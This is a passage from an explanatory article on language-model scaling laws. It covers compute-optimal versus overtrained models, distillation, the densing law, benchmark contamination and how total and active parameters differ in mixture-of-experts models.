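*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. It starts from the Chinchilla formula, leaves embedding parameters out of the count, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and considers only models in the size range they trained. This raises the exponent to between 0.74 and 0.78. Embeddings make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters, so leaving them out greatly understates the size of small models and makes the best size seem to grow faster than it does. An experiment with five tiny models gave an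 exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

These errors all shrink as models get larger, but this helped developers little because they had used a rule derived from small models to choose the size of very large ones.

### Overtraining

Chinchilla was the best model for a given amount of training compute, but developers also have to pay to run their models. Inference compute depends on a model's size, not how long it trained, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, which is called overtraining.

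Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the running cost to the calculation. They fixed the loss that the developer wants to reach and looked for the combination of N and D with the lowest total:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

In one of their examples, a developer plans a model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion model to the same loss would cut total compute by 17%. Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants, and with the corrected ones the saving is larger, at 28%:

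| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 577 billion |
| Predicted loss | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10²² FLOP | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Inference compute | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | 7.2 × 10²² FLOP | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP |

The developer can cut almost half the parameters by using about a fifth more training compute, with no predicted loss of quality. Developers can therefore easily lower parameter count without lowering capability, which is a serious weakness in a proxy. A developer facing a legal limit on parameters could have stayed under it this way and saved money.

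In practice the incentive is even stronger than FLOP counts suggest. Chips typically run at 40% to 60% of their rated speed during training, but this can fall to about 1% when a model writes its answer one token at a time. For a model of Chinchilla's quality that processes 2 trillion tokens in use, Sardana and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter design takes only 1.3% more compute than the best alternative but costs 36% more. To make this calculation, a developer must guess before training how much people will use the model.

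Erdil argues that many developers underestimated demand, which surged after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He gives this as one reason leading models got smaller after 2023. Meta's Llama models show how training compute could grow while model size stayed the same. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both include a version with 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained the Llama 2 version on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 version on 15 trillion.

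It was not obvious that small models could make use of so much text, because Hoffmann and colleagues had mostly tested ratios below 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, most at ratios up to 1,000 and the smallest at up to 10,000. Loss kept falling across the whole range, and average benchmark scores rose as loss fell. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for an ordinary transformer with 238 million parameters, whose perplexity fell from 14.65 to 12.15 when the training text grew from 12.5 billion to 100 billion tokens.

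The gains from more training data shrink as the ratio of tokens to parameters rises, and they shrink faster than the formula predicts when researchers fit it only to models with ordinary ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which every model used for the fit has the same ratio. On average, Chinchilla's formula accounted for 78% of the variation in loss among models with other ratios, and Kaplan's for only 50%. The savings in the table above are therefore more reliable than calculations for ratios in the thousands.

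### Tokens per parameter since GPT-3

Developers have trained models, especially small ones, on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. The newer models in this table are all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
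| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta chose 405 billion parameters for its largest model because that was roughly the compute-optimal size for its budget. It trained the smaller models "for much longer than is compute-optimal" because they then perform better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. Alibaba went further with Qwen3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says every model in the family trained on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion with a higher share of science, code and reasoning, and finally hundreds of billions from long documents. The European Commission's example of a model with 600 million parameters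 trained on 36 trillion tokens has a ratio of 60,000 tokens per parameter.

Such cases are common. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 models whose developers had published both parameter counts and training token counts. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Developers of the most advanced closed models rarely publish either number. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that these models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter. They add that reinforcement learning is another reason to keep models small, because it also requires a model to generate a great deal of text.

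Because these ratios differ so much, parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much training a model has had. GPT-3 has more than twenty times as many parameters as Qwen3 8B, but by the 6ND rule, Qwen3 8B took over five times as much compute to train.

### What more text cannot replace

The Chinchilla formula still includes a term for parameter count, so if two models train on the same text in the same way, the larger one should have the lower loss. Meta's Llama 3 results fit this. The three models trained on about the same amount of text, and after post-training they scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% on MMLU, from smallest to largest. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they scored 32.8%, 46.7% and 51.1%.

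The formula also limits how far a developer can shrink a model, because the term A/N^α remains however much text the model trains on. With the corrected constants, a model needs at least 11 billion parameters to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss, even with unlimited text of the same kind. Harm de Vries had suggested in 2023 that the smallest workable size was about 30% of the compute-optimal one, which for Chinchilla would be 21 billion parameters. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for such a critical size, since the loss of their models never stopped falling. But their experiments do not rule out a limit, because a loss can keep falling without ever getting below a certain level.

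Llama 3 8B is below both of these sizes. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.02, worse than Gopher's. Yet Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher than Chinchilla on MMLU (69.4% against 67.6%). Some of this is due to post-training, which Meta's model had and Chinchilla did not. The formula's constants were also fitted to the text and methods DeepMind used in 2022, and Meta had changed both. Llama 3 was still a fairly standard dense transformer, and Meta attributes its improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better and more varied data and larger-scale training.

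## How better data and distillation shrank models

Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft released in 2024, scored above 60% on MMLU with 3.8 billion parameters. DeepMind's Gopher had scored 60.0% with 280 billion. Extra training text cannot account for the whole difference, because under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with fewer than about 7 billion parameters could not reach Gopher's predicted loss even with unlimited text of the kind DeepMind used. Developers had also improved the text and their model designs, and many had begun training small models on the outputs of larger ones.

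The smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU shrank about 18-fold in two years, from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters in 2022 to Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a 142-fold reduction because it starts with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Chinchilla is the better starting point because it came out shortly before PaLM and scored 67.6%.

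The threshold has kept falling since. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5-2B* gives scores for several of Alibaba's small models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. Without writing out any reasoning first, Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.4% and Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 48.5%. The two tests are not identical, but a model with under 2 billion parameters can now roughly match a score that took 70 billion in 2022.

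### Filtered and synthetic text

Web pages contain a lot of text that teaches a model little, such as menus, advertisements and copies of other pages. Developers extract the main text, remove duplicates and then filter what is left. OpenWebText, a public dataset from 2019, included only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted enough, which left about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, public datasets such as UltraFineWeb started from scrapes of the whole web and used a classifier trained to predict which documents would improve a model.

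Filtering matters most for small models because they have little capacity to waste. It also discards text, so a developer who filters very strictly has to train on the remainder dozens of times. Patel and Han point out that this works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

One way to get more training text is to have a model write it. A model can produce this synthetic data by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers, or by writing out solutions to mathematics problems. AI companies use a lot of it. Patel and Han leave open how far synthetic data can extend a dataset without hurting the model trained on it.

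Researchers measured the effect of better public datasets. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public dataset and one published training recipe, which covered the model's design and settings. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

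At the largest budget, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two effects were nearly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

These are gains in compute, and model size shrinks by less. Compute-optimal model size grows with about the square root of compute, so a 12-fold gain allows a model about 3.5 times smaller. If the data and recipe gains multiply, together they allow a model nearly 7 times smaller.

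Patel and Han doubt that the results carry over to large models. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough for a compute-optimal model of about 290 million parameters, and GPT-3 took more than 30,000 times as much compute. They suspect that large models have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text, which would make filtering less valuable. They also think the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of work on model design, because much of that work went into making very large training runs possible.

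### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, trains on the outputs of another model, the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, describe the version that developers use in pretraining. Both models read the same text. At each position the teacher gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the training program adjusts the student to match those probabilities. The student's loss at one position is:

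loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × log (student's probability for it)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula with a cruder target, which gives the token that actually came next a probability of 1 and every other token 0.

Suppose the text so far is "She sat down on the" and the next word is "chair". Ordinary training only pushes up the probability of "chair". A teacher model might give "chair" 50%, "sofa" 30% and "floor" 20%, so the student also learns that the other two words would have made sense. If the student gives the three words 40%, 40% and 20%, its loss is 1.52 bits. Matching the teacher exactly would lower the loss to 1.49 bits, the teacher's uncertainty.

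Researchers do not agree on why training a student model on its teacher's probabilities helps. One theory is that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers carry useful information, and another is that the probabilities are a less noisy target than single words. A developer who can see only the teacher's finished text does not have these probabilities and has to train the student on the text as synthetic data.

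Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Lowering that loss improved the student up to a point. Beyond that point, a better teacher produced a worse student because its predictions were too hard for the student to imitate.

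"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that distillation in pretraining cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute, so it does not raise the limit on what a model of a given size can learn. It gets a small model to a given loss more efficiently, but only up to a certain amount of training, which is higher for larger students, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

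That conclusion may not extend to post-training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments covered only pretraining on existing text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it.

Student models can also pick up their teachers' mistakes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions and compared pairs of models on the obscure questions that both got wrong. Models from different developers almost never gave the same wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same one as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models 36% to 50% of the time. Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained ERNIE heavily on text from several other models, though the evidence is indirect.

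### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly models were shrinking. They define a model's capability density as:

density = (parameters a reference model would need for the same score) / (the model's actual parameters)

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion reference model has a density of 3.

The reference model is mostly hypothetical. Xiao and colleagues trained six small models, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts loss on benchmark answers from model size and amount of training text. They then used larger finished models to fit a second curve, from loss to benchmark score. To find a model's density, they work backwards from its score to a loss, and then to the size a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

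They applied this to 29 open-weight models, before any post-training, on five benchmarks of exam questions, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By late 2024 the best models had reached about 3. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the record density rises by 0.0073 per day, so the record doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days, though the paper's headline figure is 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports an update with 51 models, in which density doubled every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025.

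The line fits well, with an R² of 0.91 (0.93 in the paper's summary). But it was fitted only to the record-holders, and records can only go up, so a good fit is less impressive than it would be for all 29 models.

Density also rises when a developer trains on more text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that this increase alone would raise density about 2.4-fold. The record density rose more than 30-fold, so better text, better designs and anything that inflated the scores would account for the remaining factor of roughly 12. This calculation is rough, and the amount of text would explain more of the rise for a larger model.

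Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, similarly object that the law might only reflect the increasing compute used to train small models. They also distrust reference models much smaller than the models being measured. Patel and Han's experiment controlled for compute and implies a far slower decline in size, though it used much smaller models.

Distillation did not generally raise density. Xiao and colleagues compared five models with the larger models they were distilled from. In some cases, developers had first pruned the larger model, removing its less useful parts. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained the others for long enough.

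### A small model in 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in early 2026. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, published these percentage scores for it and for two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 79.1 | 74.8 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 76.2 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
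| AA-LCR (questions about long documents) | 57.0 | 30.7 | 50.7 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (mathematics contest) | 76.8 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 55.8 | 74.6 | 82.7 |

On exam questions, Qwen3.5-4B nearly matches an OpenAI model with about thirty times as many parameters. The difference in computation is smaller than that ratio suggests, because the OpenAI model is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its parameters on each token.

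Qwen3.5-4B also writes out long reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), an independent test, scored it at 27 on an index of several benchmarks, up from 18 for the previous 4-billion-parameter model. It wrote about 240 million tokens to complete the index, while the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, wrote 86 million. Some of the improvement therefore comes from inference compute.

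### Leaked questions and training for the test

If benchmark questions end up in a model's training text, a problem called contamination, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Stanford HAI cites a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination in many models' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Xiao and colleagues tested models before post-training partly for this reason, but they concede that many developers mix similar material into pretraining and that some models are over-optimized for benchmarks.

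Even a modest leak of test answers can distort estimates of density. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3, the MMLU score rose by about 4.5 points per doubling in size. A leak that added 4.5 points would therefore make a model look twice as large as it is, the same gain the densing law predicts over three months. To explain the 18-fold reduction from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, however, leaked answers would need to have added about 19 points to Phi-3-mini's score. Contamination on that scale is hard to rule out for a single model, but it is unlikely to explain gains across many developers and tests.

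Small models also do well on questions they cannot have seen. GPT-OSS-20B came out three months before the November 2025 mathematics contest and still scored 81.8% on it.

A developer can also tune a model to a type of test without leaking any questions. The scores of Qwen3.5-4B fit this pattern. It beats GPT-OSS-20B on exam questions but trails it by 19 points on programming, so its apparent equality with much larger models would be of little use to a buyer who wanted a programming model. Filtering can have the same effect. If a classifier picks documents because they raise benchmark scores, it may favour text that resembles the benchmarks. Some of Patel and Han's 12-fold gain could come from that, but their experiment cannot show how much.

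### Facts take up space

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can recall the year a particular museum opened only if that fact is stored in its parameters. Li therefore expected better training to improve factual recall only slightly at a given size, and tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026.

If the densing law applied to obscure facts, accuracy on them at a fixed model size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points per month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true rate is probably no more than about a quarter of the predicted rate. The table compares this with developers' published results on other benchmarks.

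| Test | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science reasoning) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions (obscure facts) | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

At Llama 3's rate of 4.5 points per doubling, the MMLU gain is equivalent to effective size doubling about every eight months. That is less than half the densing law's rate, though the law describes the best models rather than the typical ones in Li's figure.

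Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which could hide an increase in knowledge because newer models more often decline to answer when unsure. But the trend was also flat in an earlier version of the study, which penalized wrong answers but not refusals. Benjamin and Lawrence rechecked that version, judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, and rejected Li's estimates of the size of closed models. The trend was still flat in every variation they tried, including separate adjustments for each developer. They disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover the recall of obscure facts.

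Artificial Analysis found the same split between general ability and factual knowledge across two generations of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its score on the general index rose from 18 to 27, while its accuracy on a test of factual knowledge went from 12.7% to 12.8%.

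## Total and active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, the parameter count measures both how much the model can store and how much computation it needs for each token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, so these two quantities need separate counts. Its total parameters are all the ones it contains, and its active parameters are the ones it uses on any one token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. It contains almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only about a fifth as many on each token.

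### One token's path through a layer

An ordinary transformer layer has one feed-forward block, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such blocks, called experts, and a router, a small matrix of parameters that chooses among them. Attention usually stays dense. Raschka explains in an introduction to the design that developers change the feed-forward block because it holds a large share of the parameters.

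The router gives every expert a score for the token, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. Only the chosen experts run. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results:

output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight.

Take a layer with four experts that keeps the top two, and a token whose list has only two numbers. The router gives the experts scores of 2.1, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.5, so experts 1 and 3 run. To get the weights, the router raises e to the power of each remaining score and divides by the sum. Since e^2.1 is 8.17 and e^1.0 is 2.72, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If expert 1 produces (4, 8) and expert 3 produces (0, −4), the layer's output is:

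0.75 × (4, 8) + 0.25 × (0, −4) = (3, 5)

The layer doesn't use experts 2 and 4 for this token, though it may use them for the next one. If the layer has GPT-3's proportions, attention has 4 × width² parameters and each expert has 8 × width². The total is then 36 × width² and the active count is 20 × width². Doubling the number of experts to eight would raise the total to 68 × width² and leave the active count unchanged, apart from a slightly larger router.

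The router learns along with the rest of the model, and without correction it tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Those experts then train faster, so the router sends them even more. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports this imbalance and adds a penalty for uneven use to the loss. DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses an adjustable bonus on each expert's score, which falls when the expert is overloaded and rises when it is underused. An expert that the router never picked would still count towards the total, so a total parameter count is only informative if this balancing works.

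According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in 58 of the model's 61 layers, a router chooses eight of 256 experts for each token, and every token also uses one shared expert. The component sizes listed in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) add up to 656 billion parameters in the experts, out of 671 billion in the model. A single token uses 23 billion of the expert parameters, along with 11 billion in attention and about 3 billion elsewhere.

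Inactive parameters still cost money. A developer has to keep all 671 billion in memory, about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, because the next token may need any of them. A company with many users also processes many tokens at once, and these call on different experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the expected number of experts in use for a batch of b tokens as:

experts in use = n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b)

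where n is the number of experts and s is the ratio of all experts to active ones. For the 256 experts in one of DeepSeek-V3's layers, that is 8 for a single token, about 163 for 32 tokens and 245 for 100. The arithmetic per token follows the active count, but the amount of data that chips must read from memory moves towards the total. Epoch AI accordingly concludes that a mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total, and more expensive than a dense model with the same active count.

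### From 137 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion

Shazeer and colleagues, at Google, built mixture-of-experts models with up to 137 billion parameters in 2017, more than a year before GPT-1 and its 117 million. They used an older design than the transformer. Their paper already listed parameters and computation separately, leaving out the embeddings and the output layer:

| Model | Parameters | Operations per word | Perplexity |
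|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |
| Low-budget mixture of experts | 4.30 billion | 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| Medium-budget mixture of experts | 4.31 billion | 33.8 million | 31.3 |
| High-budget mixture of experts | 4.37 billion | 142.7 million | 28.0 |

The three mixture-of-experts models have almost the same number of parameters, and those that use more computation perform better, with lower perplexity. In another set of runs, Shazeer and colleagues added parameters by increasing the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while holding computation at about 8 million operations per word. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity than ordinary models with the same computation.

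*Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021) applied the idea to transformers at a much larger scale, up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues had thought that a router needed to pick at least two experts to learn, but the Switch Transformer worked with one. Smaller versions trained up to seven times faster than comparable T5 models on the same hardware.

Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, brought the design to widely used open-weight models. Its name suggests 56 billion parameters, but the experts share their attention layers, so the total is 47 billion. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) puts the active count at about 13 billion, with two of eight experts running in each layer. The other 34 billion parameters belong to the six idle experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that the model outperformed Llama 2 70B, a dense model with more than five times as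 many active parameters. The router's choice of experts seemed to depend more on syntax than on topic.

Since then the active share has shrunk considerably. The table gives both counts for some prominent open-weight models.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | January 2024 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
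| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when its weights became public. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that each token uses 16 of the model's 896 experts. The largest Chinese models before it were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

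News reports usually give the total parameter count. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, called parameters "a primary measure of an AI's capabilities" and did not mention active counts. The total is easier to raise than the active count. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an increase from 192 to 256 experts per layer in this South Korean model. Judging by the size of each expert, that added roughly 170 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

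### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The 6ND rule for training compute needs the active count, because inactive parameters take no part in the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion:

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second figure agrees with the training budget that Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Mistakenly using the total parameter count in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would imply that DeepSeek-V3 took more compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

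DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, under the same conditions:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile, a text collection (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| MATH (contest problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
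| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 is clearly ahead in mathematics, programming and exam questions, about level on facts and behind on RACE. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, comparing its own model with a competitor's. It had also raised the share of mathematics and programming in its training text, which probably explains part of the lead in those subjects. The two models have almost equal loss on the Pile, which is a better guide to what the design achieved because it depends less directly on strength in any particular subject.

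An elevenfold saving in compute is plausible for this design. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) defines efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a certain loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. The study predicts a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, the same share as DeepSeek-V3's 8 out of 256. It also finds that leverage grows with compute, and DeepSeek-V3 used over 300 times that 10²² FLOP. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the predicted sevenfold leverage held for the Ling 2.0 models, which have up to a trillion parameters.

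### The dense equivalent of a mixture-of-experts model

One way to restore a single number is to ask how large a dense model would have to be to reach the same loss. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, called this the effective parameter count. They trained 168 models, most with between 2 and 512 experts, using three different routing methods and 130 billion tokens each. Their law for the loss L is:

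log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of active parameters, Ê is the number of experts with an adjustment for very small and very large numbers, and a, b, c and d are constants. The third term allows the benefit of extra experts to depend on the size of the model. Setting this loss equal to that of a dense model and solving for the dense model's size gives, for 128 experts and the best of the three routing methods:

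effective parameters ≈ 199 × N^0.808

Because the exponent is below 1, the advantage of adding experts shrinks as models grow. Clark and colleagues found that a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts matches a dense model with 55 million parameters. For a model with 1 billion active parameters and the same number of experts, their formula gives a dense equivalent of just under 4 billion. It predicts that extra experts would stop helping at 937 billion active parameters.

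Later studies have overturned that last conclusion. Clark and colleagues had trained every model on the same number of tokens, and warned that the cutoff would probably rise with more tokens. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ludziejewski and colleagues varied training length and expert size, and found that mixture-of-experts models can beat dense ones at any compute budget. The leverage results support this finding, since they show the advantage growing with compute.

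Another result from Clark and colleagues has held up better. They also varied how many experts run per token and how many layers have experts, and found that these details made little difference once they could predict the loss from total parameters and computation per token. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reviews the field and finds that studies agree that total parameters, active parameters or both matter most, though they disagree on much else.

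### More experts on a fixed budget

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of training compute should divide it between total parameters and computation per token. They define sparsity S as the share of experts that stay inactive, and extend the Chinchilla formula with two terms for it:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

In this formula, N is the total number of parameters. The last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size.

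With compute fixed and no limit on memory, sparser models always reached a lower loss. The best total parameter count rose with sparsity, while the best active count fell. A sparser model has more room to store what it learns, and because each token takes less compute, the same budget covers more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds the same pattern at every budget it tests. Among the best models for a given budget, ranking by total parameters therefore gives the right order, while ranking by active parameters reverses it.

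Still, the total parameter count is not a reliable guide in general. When Abnar and colleagues fixed both the total and the training compute, loss fell with sparsity up to a point and then rose, because a small model that activates very few parameters does too little computation on each token. Two models with the same total and training compute can therefore differ in loss, and the better one may be sparse. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which draws on more than 280 experiments, finds that a mixture-of-experts model can use limited memory better than a dense one, contrary to the usual view.

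*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, learning the repeated text itself at the expense of predicting new text. Extra experts therefore help less when a developer has run out of new text and has to reuse documents.

### Memory and reasoning

Total and active parameter counts affect performance in ways that loss does not fully capture. Abnar and colleagues found that models with the same loss usually did equally well on tests of common sense, language understanding and world knowledge, however sparse they were, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suggest that such tasks depend on how much computation the model performs while answering, but say this needs further testing.

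*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) also distinguishes memorizing from reasoning. Adding experts kept improving recall, but gains on reasoning tasks levelled off, and the models fell behind dense ones with the same total parameter count. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested this further by varying the number of experts, the number that run per token and the width of the model. Models that ran more experts per token reasoned better even when their pretraining loss was the same. Reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per parameter and got worse when the ratio was too low, while memorization improved with more parameters. High sparsity remained a good choice when text was abundant.

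These results fit the finding that models need parameters to store obscure facts. *Optimal Sparsity* also tested the reasoning result after reinforcement learning and found that this training did not erase it.

DeepSeek-V3's scores match this pattern only in part. It trails Llama 3.1 405B on the reading test RACE, as expected of a sparse model, but leads by 3 points on DROP, another reading test. Its largest leads are in mathematics and programming, where sparse models should be weakest, and it barely leads on factual questions, where its larger total parameter count should help. Its training text probably mattered more than its sparsity. It was also trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 22 for each of its 671 billion parameters, close to the ratio that *Optimal Sparsity* found best for reasoning.

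Newer models trained on similar text show the effect of total parameter count more clearly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, trained on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens respectively. DeepSeek attributes Flash's lower scores on knowledge to its smaller parameter count. Flash comes close to Pro on reasoning if it can write more before answering. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern for its model, which has 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. The model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most agentic and coding benchmarks, with fewer active parameters than all but one of the models compared, but it is further behind on factual accuracy.

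### Testing the geometric mean

A popular rule of thumb estimates the dense equivalent of a mixture-of-experts model as the geometric mean of its two counts:

effective parameters ≈ √(total × active)

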